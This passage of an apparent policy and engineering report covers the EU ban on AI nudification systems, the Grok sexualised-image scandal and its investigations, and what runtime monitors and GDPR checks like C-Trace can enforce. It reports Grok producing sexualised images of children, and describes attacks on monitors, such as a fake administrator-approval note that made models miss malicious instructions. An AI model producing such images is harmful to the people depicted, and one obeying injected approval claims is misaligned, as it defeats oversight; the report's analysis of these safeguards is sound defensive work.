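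A filter that was state of the art when a product was released may not be an adequate safeguard a year later. A provider could argue that a regulator must judge safeguards as they stood at release, because the ban applies to "placing on the market" and "putting into service", which the Act defines by reference to a system's first supply. That reading would benefit providers that neglect their products after release. But the required safeguards include the ability to correct observed or reported misuse, most of which comes to light after release. If users have found a way past the filter and the provider has done nothing, the filter's former quality is a weak defence. Its age matters much less if nobody has found a way past it. The case is harder when better filters exist, no one has reported a failure, and the provider has not looked for one.

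The ban requires a reproducible outcome, so it does not cover a system that fails once and cannot be made to fail again, however bad the image. Showing that a failure was a one-off is hard, because image generators vary their output. Suppose a certain request produces a forbidden image once in 10,000 tries. Engineers who repeat it 100 times have a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong, but a service that handles millions of similar requests will keep producing such images. A provider relying on this exception needs enough records to reconstruct the failure and enough repeat attempts to make a negative result meaningful.

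### The Grok images

A very large-scale failure occurred about eleven months before the ban. It involved Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI that is available both as a standalone service and through an account on the social network X. In late 2025 and early 2026, users could upload a photo of a real person and have Grok alter it with a simple text prompt. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that some of the results showed children undressed or in sexualised positions. It cites a figure from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images generated by Grok and spread on X.

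At the start of January, X's safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to the Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Under the new ban, such a warning would do little to help the provider comply, because users' requests for illegal images are the foreseeable misuse that the safeguards have to address.

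Ofcom's *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026), published on 3 February, describes the British media regulator's next steps. Ofcom had contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. By the time of the update, X had said that it had taken measures to address the problem. The update doesn't describe those measures or assess whether they worked, and the investigation continued. Under the EU ban, a provider would have to do more than announce measures, because the recitals call for safeguards that demonstrably work.

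Several regulators opened investigations, and they were not all examining the same thing.

| Regulator | Opened | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | 12 January 2026 | Whether X assessed and reduced the risk of the images spreading, and removed them quickly |
| European Commission | 26 January 2026 | X's compliance with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms |
| Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data protection regulator | 3 February 2026 | Whether X and xAI used personal data lawfully and built safeguards against harmful images |

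The data protection investigation comes closest to the question in the new EU ban, because it covers how the companies developed Grok and whether they had safeguards against generating the images. Ofcom's investigation is mainly about what happened to the images on X, because the UK's Online Safety Act covers only services where users share content with one another, search services and services that publish pornography. A chatbot that talks to one user at a time, does not search the web and can't produce pornography falls outside the law. Ofcom therefore concluded that it could not investigate the standalone version of Grok for creating illegal images. It could only consider whether xAI had broken the rules on age checks for pornography.

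The EU ban does not have this gap because it applies to the system that makes the image, whether or not anyone shares the result. The UK has dealt with the problem partly through criminal law. Since 6 February 2026, it has been an offence to create or request an intimate image of someone without their consent. Further offences cover people who make or supply the tools, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on those offences.

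The ban doesn't apply retroactively, but what happened with Grok in January is a useful test of its wording. Users needed only a photo and a few words to make the images, without any technical modification. Thousands of similar images are good evidence that the outcome was reproducible. Unless Grok was intended to make such images, its legality under the ban would have depended on its safeguards.

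Vergnolle is scathing about those safeguards, which she believes the company removed or never built. She cites a legal complaint alleging that Grok lacked "industry-standard guardrails", and internal documents suggesting that its safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. The service had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. The complaint's allegation matters more under the new test, because a provider without protections that its competitors commonly use will struggle to show that it matched the state of the art. The team's size is weaker evidence, since three people could run a good filter, although they would have trouble following up reports from a service that large.

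### Enforcement and guidance so far

None of the three investigations applies the new ban. In October 2026, Ofcom, the UK regulator, was still publishing updates on its case (*Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest*, 2026). On 3 December, Vergnolle treated the Commission's case as undecided.

She also asks whether Europe needed a new rule when it had not yet enforced the old ones. She has a point about X, which already had to identify and reduce the risks from its service. But the Digital Services Act places that duty only on very large platforms and search engines, and a nudification app with a few thousand customers is neither. Under the ban, regulators also judge the product directly instead of relying on a platform to assess its own risks. They still have to decide whether a particular set of safeguards was good enough, which is the hard part.

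The Commission has published draft guidelines explaining how it would apply the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to EUbusiness' *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps comes into force* (2026). The draft complements its 2025 guidelines on the other forbidden practices, which the European Commission describes as non-binding; the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on interpretation. Providers have to comply with the ban now, before the guidelines explaining its test are final.

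National authorities and the AI Office share enforcement. EUbusiness also reports that individuals and organisations can complain to them or go directly to court. The Commission has separately used the Digital Services Act to question Google, Apple and Meta about nudification apps on their services, including what they do to stop people from finding and downloading the apps. This may reach small app makers faster than pursuing each one under the AI Act.

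Jarovsky (2026) points out in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the maximum fine for large companies is €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is higher, while for small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower. An app maker with a turnover of €2 million would therefore face a fine of at most €140,000 rather than €35 million. Whether that deters anyone depends on how profitable the app is and whether an authority can find its owner.

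The amended Act makes the Commission responsible for enforcement when an AI system forms part of a very large platform, as Grok does in X. According to the recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union, the first place to look is the platform's own risk assessments, mitigation measures and audits under the Digital Services Act. X has published three annual risk reports, and according to Vergnolle none mentions Grok. In one, X rates the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The AI Office can still conduct its own investigation, but Vergnolle wants the Commission to use the present case to establish that platforms can't leave integrated services out of their reports.

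## Which rules a runtime control can enforce

Since the 1970s, security engineers have studied what one program can enforce by checking another program's actions and blocking some of them. Their results settle much of the third premise, that a control can recognise a breach from the information that reaches it. Whether it can depends largely on the form of the rule, and for some rules a better classifier would not help.

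### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers, but it worried that legitimate users might write programs to reach files above their clearance. An expert panel's report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), recommended building systems around a reference monitor. Every time a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what the user may do. In the terms used here, a reference monitor is a form of filtering, despite its name, because it blocks as well as observes.

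The panel required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, to handle every attempt at access, and to be small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured". Honeywell's GCOS III operating system, with its supporting software, had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to meet the last requirement. Hiring people to attack a system could not replace analysis. Anderson reports that every known team hired to do this had broken in, and points out that a failed attack would only have left the system's security unknown.

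A classifier in front of a chatbot can meet the requirement that nothing bypasses it, because all text passes through one channel in each direction. The requirement is harder to meet for agents, as Toyoda and colleagues' fifteen paths showed. The Air Force panel's partial remedy was to restrict what users could do. It thought a machine that only answered database queries could be made secure long before one on which users wrote their own programs. Similarly, the shop's agent is easier to control with three fixed tools than with permission to run code.

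Customers can't tamper with a classifier that runs on the provider's server, so it can pass the panel's test, but an attacker may have written the text it reads. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, asked language models to pick out malicious instructions, then added a short note to each instruction saying that an administrator had already approved it. The note raised the miss rates of eight of the eleven models by 20 to 60 percentage points. The shop's consent check doesn't have this weakness because it looks only at recorded opt-ins.

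The classifier fails the third requirement. It may have billions of parameters, and nobody can list the inputs it misclassifies. Shrinking it would not fully solve the problem, because categories such as harassment have no exact definition to verify it against.

Some recent designs therefore keep classifiers out of the part that makes the final decision. *Agenra* (2026) describes a small core that authorises an agent's tool calls. Its developers proved properties of the core in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. They still have to trust the scanners and human reviewers that give the core its information. The core checks that an approval exists and that nobody uses it twice, but not whether the reviewer was right to give it. *Tether* (2026) uses Lean to prove that a written policy rules out a given bad outcome in runs of any length. This is useful because people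 make mistakes when they write policies, and even the paper's test policy has 24 rules and many lists of exceptions.

Proofs of this kind don't need to assume anything about the language model. The one in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) assumes only that the monitor intercepts the agent's actions and that software correctly describes those actions to the monitor. Under these assumptions, a shop could prove that no refund above €500 goes out without approval, whatever the model proposes. But the second assumption may not hold. If the software labels an unlawful marketing email as a service message, the monitor can let it through even though the proof is valid.

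### What blocking can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only halt a program that is about to break one. The monitor observes one run at a time, so whether a run breaks the rule must depend on that run alone. It also can't predict what the program will do next, so it must reject a run as soon as the run breaks the rule, even if later steps might have put things right. Finally, every breach must show after a finite number of steps, or the monitor could never act on it.

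Rules that meet these conditions are called safety properties. They require that some definite bad thing never happens. (The term is technical, and a safety property need not make anyone safer.) If P is the set of runs that obey the rule, then for every run σ outside P there is a step i such that

σ[1..i] followed by τ is outside P, for every continuation τ.

In other words, once the first i steps have happened, nothing can repair the breach.

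Schneider gives the example of a program that must not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states. It allows everything until the program reads the file, then blocks any attempt to send. By contrast, no halting monitor can guarantee that a customer who has paid will get the service. It can stop the seller from doing anything else after taking the money, but it can't make the seller deliver, and at any moment the delivery might still be on its way.

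The same limit applies to controls that block one action and let the agent continue. Schneider found that letting the program try a different step would not make more rules enforceable, and Ray proves a similar limit for checks on agents' tool calls.

### What holding and inserting add

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) considers monitors that can also suppress a program's actions and insert actions of their own. Such a monitor can hold back a series of actions while the program continues as if they had run, then release them together once the series complies with the policy.

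Suppose a rule requires every session in which a program does something to eventually include an audit entry. A halting monitor can't enforce this, because a session without an entry may still get one. The stronger monitor holds the program's actions until the entry appears. If it never appears, none of those actions reach the outside world, so the program has not broken the rule.

Ligatti and colleagues require a monitor to be sound, meaning that its output always obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it leaves lawful runs unchanged. Without the transparency requirement, a monitor that blocked everything would count as a perfect enforcer of any prohibition. They prove that a monitor able to suppress and insert actions can enforce a wider class of rules, which includes every safety property that a computer can check and that permits doing nothing. An endless run obeys a rule in this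 class exactly when it keeps reaching points at which the run so far is lawful.

The method fails when an action needs a response from the outside world. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide that the email should not have been sent. Ray treats agents' actions as irreversible for similar reasons, and concludes that a check before each tool call can enforce less than a monitor that holds actions back. But *Kairos* (2026) describes an agent monitor that does hold actions in a staging area and releases them later. The monitor must tell the agent when it refuses an action, so that the agent doesn't continue as if the action had gone through.

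Both are right, but about different actions. The shop can hold a marketing email for an hour without anyone minding, but not a question to the delivery company, because the agent is waiting for the answer.

### Five legal rules

| Rule | Form | What a control can do |
|---|---|---|
| Never disclose someone's data after they request erasure | Safety property | Block the disclosure |
| Tell users that they are talking to an AI | Safety property, if the notice must come first | Insert the notice |
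| Answer an erasure request within a deadline | Safety property, but nobody can stop the clock | Warn staff or insert an answer |
| Do not discriminate between groups | Concerns many runs together | Estimate the gap and adjust later decisions |
| Do not cause psychological harm | Depends on facts outside the event trace | Enforce a substitute rule |

The rule against disclosure after an erasure request has the same form as Schneider's file example. The request moves the control from one state to the other, and the control then blocks any disclosure. The event trace must cover more than one conversation, because a customer may ask for erasure in March and the agent may disclose the data in June.

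The control must also recognise the data. A call to the lookup tool contains a customer number, so the control can check it exactly. A reply about "the woman in flat 4 who returned two kettles" contains no number, and Ray treats whether a text contains personal data as a question only a fallible judge can answer. The shop should therefore block the lookup as well as check the reply, since the agent is much less likely to repeat a record it never received.

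A rule that users must be told they are talking to an AI is a safety property if the notice must come before the first reply, as Article 50 in effect requires. A control that could only block outputs would enforce this rule by keeping the chatbot silent, so it is better to use one that inserts the notice. If the law required the notice only at some point in the conversation, a halting monitor could not detect a breach until the conversation had ended.

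The deadline for responding to an erasure request, usually one month under EU data protection law, is harder to enforce. A control can recognise the breach exactly, when the time runs out, but can't prevent it by blocking. Schneider uses a similar rule, that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource, to show that some safety properties are unenforceable. A monitor can't stop time from passing, and halting the program that answers requests would only make a late answer more likely.

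A control that can insert actions might delete the record and send a confirmation on day 29. That works for simple cases, but somebody may first have to confirm who made the request or decide whether tax law requires the shop to keep an invoice. Another option is to add a prohibition that a control can enforce, such as barring the agent from using the customer's record while the request is open. The shop could still answer late, but the delay would harm the customer less. *VIGIL* (2026), a system that enforces the written instructions for agents' tasks, handles some obligations this way, by requiring the agent to meet them before it releases its result.

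### Discrimination across many runs

If the shop's ranking tool rejects a 55-year-old, that run alone doesn't show whether the tool discriminates by age, because the answer depends on what happened, or would have happened, to other applicants. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) call requirements on whole sets of runs hyperproperties. One of their examples is a limit on a system's average response time over all runs, which a single slow response neither breaks nor satisfies.

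They also point out that a limit on the average within each run is an ordinary rule about single runs. This suggests getting round the problem by treating a whole series of decisions as one long run. Suppose the shop has 100 applicants, half of them over fifty, and requires the two groups' interview rates to be within ten percentage points of each other. The tool has picked 20 of the 50 younger applicants, or 40%, so it must pick at least 15 of the older ones. If it has picked only 8 of the first 40 older applicants, a control can still meet the limit by ensuring that at least 7 of the last 10 get an interview.

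*Fairness Shields* (2024) describes controls that work broadly like this. In tests on several classifiers, they kept the bias within the limit in every run when the number of decisions was fixed in advance. When the limit applied separately to each successive period, they succeeded in most runs but not all, because the guarantee then relies on an assumption about how rarely members of each group appear. The loss of performance was mostly small but grew as the limit became stricter. The field is young, and *Energy Shields for Fairness* (2026) identified only one earlier work that enforced fairness during use rather than measuring it.

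I would not expect an employment lawyer to be content with this, though.

The last ten older applicants would get interviews partly because of their age, which may itself be unlawful. Discrimination law also rarely uses a fixed gap between rates as its only test.

Under another version of the rule, changing an applicant's age must not change the result. One run can't show this either, but a control can submit the same application again with a different age and compare the results. Schneider's limit doesn't apply, because it covers only monitors that have no information about alternative runs. The comparison will miss discrimination through details that suggest age, such as a graduation year, unless the control changes those too.

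### Harm outside the event trace

Psychological harm can depend on the user as well as the conversation. Two customers of a companion chatbot could have identical conversations that comfort one and make the other, who was already ill, much worse. A control that reads only the conversations must treat both the same way, so even with a perfect classifier it either lets the harm through or blocks a harmless exchange. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) makes the general point that a safeguard can decide only on what it observes and can suppress only what the system controls.

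Extra information would sometimes help. The ill customer may mention a diagnosis, or write the next day that the conversation upset them, although by then the harm has happened. Without such information, the company has to enforce a substitute rule, such as never giving instructions for self-harm. A control may enforce that rule well, but people can still come to harm in conversations that never break it. The third premise therefore fails for the original rule whenever the relevant facts never reach the control.

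### Failing open and failing closed

A formal result from Ray supports failing closed, or blocking the action, when a control breaks or can't decide. Ray shows that, for a safety property, blocking an action never turns a lawful run into an unlawful one. If the shop's consent check crashes, for example, an unsent email can't breach the consent rule. Kaptein and colleagues are therefore right, for prohibitions, that only failing closed is acceptable where regulation requires a guarantee.

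A control that fails closed, blocking all output when it breaks, is wrong for rules that require a company to act. If the software that checks a shop's answers to erasure requests crashes and holds every answer, the shop will miss its deadlines. For psychological harm, neither failing closed nor failing open, which lets output through unchecked, is safe. A user who writes that they want to die would get either no reply or an unchecked one.

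Failing closed when a control is uncertain is also more disruptive than doing so when it is broken, because uncertainty is much more common. In one of Ray's experiments, a cautious check cut successful attacks on an agent from 45 to 4 in 949 runs, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25% to 18%. Blocking also changed what the agent did next, and the proof that blocking is harmless covers only the blocked action. In a separate comparison of 389 tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the check, but 5 succeeded only with it.

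### Runtime assurance in aircraft

An aircraft can't fail closed by stopping in mid-air, so aviation engineers use runtime assurance, in which a monitor transfers control from a function they can't fully verify to a backup they trust. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the best-known design, called Simplex. A complex controller normally flies the aircraft, and a switch transfers control to a simpler safety controller when the monitor detects an imminent violation. The Boeing 777 has such an arrangement, according to *Certified Control* (2021). Its main controller is highly optimised, and a second one, based on the control laws of the older 747, keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design.

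A backup is useless if it takes over too late. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) defines a recoverable state as one from which the safety controller can keep the system within its limits permanently. Before each short interval, the software calculates what would happen if the complex controller acted once more and the safety controller then took over. If the system could leave its limits, the software doesn't let the complex controller act.

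ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) makes this approach an industry standard. It offers runtime assurance as an alternative to proving a function safe at the design stage, and one of its worked examples is an autopilot based on machine learning. AI regulators face much the same difficulty with design-stage proof, because nobody can verify a language model by reading its design.

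*ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, explains a draft of the standard that several of them helped to write. Under the draft, the monitor, the switch and the backup must meet the level of assurance that the complex function would otherwise have needed. Every condition in which the complex function operates must also have a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a backup that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the designers must build it or forbid the function to operate in that condition.

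*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that checks during operation can replace verifying in advance that a backup controller is safe. In one case study, neural networks steered groups of F-16s without collisions, even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. The checks still depend on predicting where each aircraft will go.

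### A trusted backup for a chatbot

The simplest backup for a chatbot is a fixed refusal. Engineers can verify it by reading it, and it satisfies most prohibitions. But it doesn't give the customer a refund for the kettle, whereas the 747-style controller still flies the plane. A web form for refunds or a set of answers checked by a lawyer would be closer to the aviation controller. An older, simpler language model would not, because it is no easier to verify that it follows the rules than it is for the new one. ASTM also allows a person to act as the backup, so the shop could hand the chat to an employee if one is available.

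The chatbot is easier to control than the aircraft in one respect. It can usually pause, so a control can hold each reply until a check has finished. Some agent actions can also be remedied afterwards. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, lists staged execution, rollback and compensating actions among the safeguards. For example, the shop could cancel an order that the agent placed by mistake, but it couldn't undo the agent's disclosure of one customer's address to another.

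The analogy fails mainly at the monitor. Engineers can use physics to calculate which states an aircraft can recover from, but no equation gives the last point at which a conversation with a distressed person can still go well, so there is no way to calculate when a chatbot's monitor should switch. Detection is hard even for robots, whose surroundings sensors can measure. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested a control layer for robots in 1,000 simulated trials. The layer stopped about 96% of unauthorised actions before they began. But when conditions changed during a task, the robot still carried on unsafely in about 22% of cases, compared with all cases without the layer.

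The rule about gaps is the part of the aviation standard that transfers best. The shop could check, for each of its agent's tools, whether a control can recognise misuse and what would take over if it did. Marketing passes because the consent record is exact and the backup is to send nothing. Refunds pass if there is a form or an employee to fall back on. A companion chatbot that talks to people in crisis would have neither a reliable monitor nor an obvious backup, so the aviation rule would keep it out of those conversations until somebody built both.

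## Turning a legal rule into a check a machine can run

The shop's record of opt-ins may be exact, but software can't compare it with an English sentence like "no marketing without consent". Someone first has to decide which of the agent's actions count as marketing, which of them use personal data, and what counts as consent. This is the practical half of the third premise. Even when a rule has a form that a control can enforce, as safety properties usually do, a programmer can still encode it incorrectly.

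Kahani and colleagues' system, C-Trace, shows each step of turning a legal rule into a check a machine can run. It covers four principles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law: consent, purpose limitation, data minimisation and the right to erasure.

### From a conversation to an event trace

C-Trace turns every step of a conversation into one of six kinds of event: a message from the user, a message from the agent, a tool call, a tool's response, a consent or an erasure. It then labels each event with the categories of personal data it contains, such as an email address or a date of birth, and the purposes it serves, such as support or marketing.

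The purpose label comes mostly from a file the shop writes in advance, which assigns a purpose to each tool. A call to the marketing tool therefore counts as marketing, whatever the email contains. The data label is harder to get right because a program called an extractor has to find the personal data in free text and in the details of each tool call. In the experiments, the extractor did this by matching text patterns.

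The conversation about the broken kettle might produce this trace:

| Event | What happens | Data categories | Purposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| e₁ | The customer reports the broken kettle and claims to have signed up for offers | Email, order number | None |
| e₂ | The agent looks up the account | Email, order number | Support |
| e₃ | The tool returns the record | Email, order number | Support |
| e₄ | The agent refunds the kettle | Order number | Support |
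| e₅ | The agent tries to send the discounts | Email | Marketing |

The trace has no consent event, because the customer's claim is just part of a message.

### The four conditions

Write C(e) for the data categories in an event e, and Π(e) for its purposes. The shop's file supplies three more things: the set D of declared purposes, the set N(π) of data that a purpose π needs, and the set L of purposes that don't require consent. In slightly simplified notation, the four conditions are:

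| Principle | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | If C(eᵢ) is not empty, then for every π in Π(eᵢ) outside L there is a j < i with eⱼ = Consent(π, yes) | Using personal data for a purpose requires earlier consent to that purpose, unless it is exempt |
| Purpose limitation | Π(eᵢ) ⊆ D | The agent may use data only for purposes that the shop has declared |
| Data minimisation | If eᵢ is a tool call, C(eᵢ) ⊆ the union of N(π) over all π in Π(eᵢ) | A tool call may contain only data that one of its purposes needs |
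| Erasure | If eᵢ = Erasure(s) and j > i, then eⱼ does not disclose s | After a person asks for erasure, no later event may disclose that person's data |

The shop declares support, sales and marketing as its purposes. Support does not require consent because the shop relies on its legitimate interest in helping customers, a separate legal ground under the GDPR. Marketing needs only an email address.

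When the agent tries to send the discounts, C-Trace checks event e₅ against all four conditions. The email passes purpose limitation because marketing is a declared purpose, data minimisation because the call contains only an email address, and the erasure condition because nobody has asked for erasure. It fails the consent condition because marketing requires consent and none of the first four events is a consent to marketing, so C-Trace blocks it.

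The control then logs ⟨P₁, 5, email, block⟩, which gives the failed condition, the event number, the data involved and the decision. A reviewer can confirm the decision by reading four earlier events. C-Trace can also redact data for some breaches. If the agent had added a date of birth to the account lookup, the control could have removed it and checked the call again.

### Why a filter needs a memory

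A filter that reads only the discount email can't tell whether the customer has opted in, so it either misses the breach or blocks a lawful email, and training can't fix this.

Kahani and colleagues tested two filters of this kind alongside C-Trace. The first, a keyword filter, blocked any tool call containing payment details, dates of birth, government ID numbers or health data. The second was Presidio, Microsoft's detector of personal data. They ran the tests on four agents: the shop's, an airline's, one that handles medical records and one that signs up bank customers.

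Each agent went through 400 dialogues designed to provoke a breach, 100 for each principle. In the consent dialogues, for example, the user falsely claimed to have given consent. A program reworded half of the dialogues in various styles, and the other half opened with text from public collections of hostile prompts. The researchers set up the agents to refuse nothing, so that any protection came from the controls.

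With no control in place, the shop's agent committed a breach in all 100 consent dialogues. The keyword filter stopped none of these breaches and Presidio stopped 2%. Both were much better at stopping breaches where the agent collected too much data, because the unnecessary date of birth appeared in the tool call. The keyword filter stopped all breaches of that kind, but it also blocked 98% of ordinary requests to the bank's agent, because banks must collect ID numbers by law.

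With perfect labels, C-Trace let no breach through on any of the four agents. It also raised no false alarm in 100 lawful dialogues per agent, half of which looked suspicious because users had volunteered sensitive details. Checking the conditions took a median of 1.8 microseconds per event, negligible compared with a call to a language model.

The zero shows only that the code does what the formulas require, because the test counted a consent breach whenever the marketing tool ran without an earlier consent event, which restates the consent condition. The researchers describe the result as a check of the logic, not a guarantee for real use. They also wrote the rules in two other languages, one of them intended for auditors, and found that the versions agreed on every trace they compared. This agreement makes a programming error unlikely, but it can't reveal a misreading of the GDPR, because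 all three versions would share it.

### When the labels are wrong

The researchers then removed some data labels at random in one test and added wrong ones at random in another. The table gives the worst result among the four agents, with miss rates from the first test and false positives from the second.

| Labels removed or added | Consent breaches missed | Excess data missed | Disclosures after erasure missed | False positive rate |
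|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 10% | 3% | 12% | 16% |
| 25% | 28% | 24% | 33% | 24% |
| 50% | 53% | 45% | 60% | 54% |

No breach of purpose limitation got through at any level, because that condition uses only the purpose label, which the test left alone. (How much trouble a false positive rate of 16% causes depends on how rare real breaches are.)

An extractor that misses an email address can hide a consent breach, because the consent condition applies only to events that contain personal data. The call to the marketing tool then seems to contain none, so the condition doesn't apply to it. With half the labels missing, about half the breaches should get through, and on the bank's agent 53% did.

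Kahani and colleagues recommend a more sensitive extractor and suggest failing closed when a category is unclear. For marketing, the shop could more simply require consent for every call to the tool and ignore the data label, because the tool can't send an email without an address. Wherever possible, a rule should depend on facts the software already has in exact form, such as the name of a tool, rather than on facts an extractor has to find in text.

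Random damage is also a fairly mild test. A real extractor tends to miss the same things each time, such as an address spelled out in words, and a user who discovers the gap can keep exploiting it. The researchers acknowledge that their simulation doesn't reproduce every way a real classifier fails.

### The reading of the law inside the code

Even with perfect labels, the formulas may not match the law. To check this, the researchers gave a language model the text of the GDPR articles, without the formulas, and asked it to assess 251 dialogues that their test had counted as breaches. The model agreed in 100% of the erasure cases, 99% of the data minimisation cases and 91% of the purpose limitation cases, but in only 71% of the consent cases. The researchers attributed this to real ambiguity about when a company needs consent to reuse a support channel for another purpose.

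The judge was the same small model that the agents ran on, so some of the disagreement may be error. But lawyers disagree about these principles too, and the kettle email is an example.

EU law has an exception to the consent rule, called the soft opt-in. Bird & Bird's *Understanding soft opt-in* lists the conditions. The company must have obtained the customer's details in the course of a sale, the marketing must be for its own similar products, the customer must have had a chance to object, and every email must include a way to unsubscribe. Our customer bought a kettle from the shop. If the checkout page let them refuse offers, the email that C-Trace blocks may be lawful, whether or not they signed up.

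The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this disputed exception in November 2025, in a case called Inteligo Media. According to Freshfields' *Consent required*, the court held that a company that meets the conditions needs no separate legal basis under the GDPR, which some data protection authorities had demanded. The firm adds that companies can now rely on the exception more confidently for users of free services. A programmer who had defined a sale as any payment above zero would have made the rule too strict.

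A data minimisation check needs someone to list the necessary data, even though the rule looks more mechanical. The French rail company SNCF Connect required customers to choose "Mr" or "Ms" when they bought tickets online. The French data protection authority rejected a complaint from an association called Mousse in 2021, according to SCL, a society for technology lawyers. In January 2025 the Court of Justice disagreed with the authority. The CJEU's *GDPR and rail transport* (2025), the court's press release, describes the title as "not objectively indispensable". Until then, a company could have listed titles as necessary data and cited the regulator's decision in its defence. With that list, C-Trace would have passed every request for a title, and its tests would have shown no errors.

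The consent formula also has a simpler gap. The GDPR lets people withdraw consent at any time, but the formula as printed requires only that they gave it at some earlier point. A customer who opts in in March and withdraws in June would still satisfy it in July. The repair is short:

there is a j < i with eⱼ = Consent(π, yes), and no k with j < k < i and eₖ = Withdrawal(π).

A company could instead handle withdrawals in its consent database, but an auditor who read only the formula would not know whether it had.

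### Letting a language model write the rules

A researcher can write four conditions by hand, but a company that must follow hundreds of legal provisions will want software to draft the conditions. *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026) tested this on Article 6 of the GDPR, which sets out the lawful grounds for using personal data. A language model found the relevant provisions, drafted if-then rules and turned them into working code. The researchers concluded that experts still had to validate the result.

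*Executable Governance for AI* (2025) does something similar for policy documents and reports that its rules closely match those written by people. However, its rule language is deliberately compact and may not capture constraints about time, such as "consent before marketing", which is a serious limitation here. *Code-as-Auditor* (2026), which covers laws including the AI Act and the GDPR, has a model write ordinary program code and repeatedly check its own work because, according to the paper, translation into symbolic rules still often produces inconsistencies and logical mistakes.

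These tools can save drafting time, but a lawyer still has to choose which legal texts to give them. For example, the soft opt-in comes from the ePrivacy Directive, not the GDPR, so a model given only the GDPR would still produce a consent rule that blocks lawful emails, even if it translated the text flawlessly.

### Scores, model judges and declared thresholds

C-Trace gives only a yes-or-no result and checks one conversation at a time. Kaptein and colleagues propose a more general kind of rule. Each of their policies takes four inputs: the agent's registered details, the steps it has taken so far, the action it proposes, and a shared record of what the company's other agents have done. The policy returns a number between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the action breaks the rule.

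The shared record lets a control catch breaches that no single conversation would reveal. At a bank, for instance, an agent that advises on a confidential deal must not pass work to an agent that trades shares. The graded score also lets the control treat an outgoing email as riskier the more sensitive the data the agent has already read.

To combine policies with scores p₁ to pₙ, the framework calculates

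v = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

and treats v as the probability that the action breaks at least one policy. This is correct only if the policies are independent. Ten policies that each return 0.1 give a v of 0.65, which might be enough to block the action. If all ten are reacting to the same fact, the true probability could be close to 0.1. Kaptein and colleagues do warn that many low scores can add up to a block that no single policy would justify.

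Their paper reports no experiments, and nobody has compared the severity scores in the product they describe with actual breaches. Its section on the AI Act matches parts of the framework to articles of the Act, such as the audit trail to Article 12 on logging and the continuous scoring to Article 9 on risk management. The match is convincing for logging, which mainly requires a record of events, but for risk management it relies on the untested scores.

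Some rules can't be expressed as formulas. *Who judges the judges?* leaves such rules in words and uses language models to apply them. In live use, each model in the panel scores replies from 0 to 1 on its assigned criteria, such as transparency or data protection. The panel scores each reply only after the user has received it, so the system monitors replies without filtering them, but it can stop using a model whose replies score too low.

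The study did not check those scores against known answers. Instead, it gave four small models 49 cases with four yes-or-no questions on each, such as whether a reply admits its limits where they matter to the user's decision. The models gave the expected answer between 51.5% and 71.9% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing. Asking the same questions in a different order cut the best model's agreement on data protection from 77.5% to 52.5%. Some models also wrote that a reply had a fault and then marked it as compliant.

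A panel of specialists averaged 72.6% over three question orders, compared with 69.1% for the best single model. But each specialist was chosen for its results on the same cases, which probably inflates the panel's score. The expected answers are also uncertain, because one person wrote the checklist and no outside expert validated it. A larger model would probably match that person's answers more often, but this would not make the person's reading of the law more reliable.

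The study also suggests treating disagreement between judges as a sign that the law is unclear, and sending those cases to a person. The idea is sensible, but the study did not test it. Because these judges are so erratic, a disagreement may mean only that the order of the questions affected one of them.

A third option is to keep the vague standard but attach a number to it. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, turn the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into 43 criteria that a system passes or fails. By their design, 29 of these run before release and 14 during use. Article 15 requires "appropriate" robustness, for example, and they set the minimum pass rate τ in a series of attack tests as

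τ = max(τ_floor, τ_baseline − δ)

Here τ_baseline is the level that the provider claims in its technical documents, δ is the largest drop it will tolerate, and τ_floor comes from a published benchmark or, eventually, an official standard. If the provider claims 95% and tolerates a drop of 3 points, and the floor is 90%, the system must pass 92% of the tests. The provider sets both τ_baseline and δ, so it can lower the threshold as far as the floor by claiming less or tolerating a larger drop.

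Paul and Nandy similarly replace bias with eight measurable features of a reply, such as how cautious the advice sounds, and test whether these change when only the user's apparent age, income, region or gender changes. In a chatbot that gave advice related to creditworthiness, three of the eight changed. The result is useful, but the provision they cite requires providers to examine their data for possible biases, while the test examines outputs.

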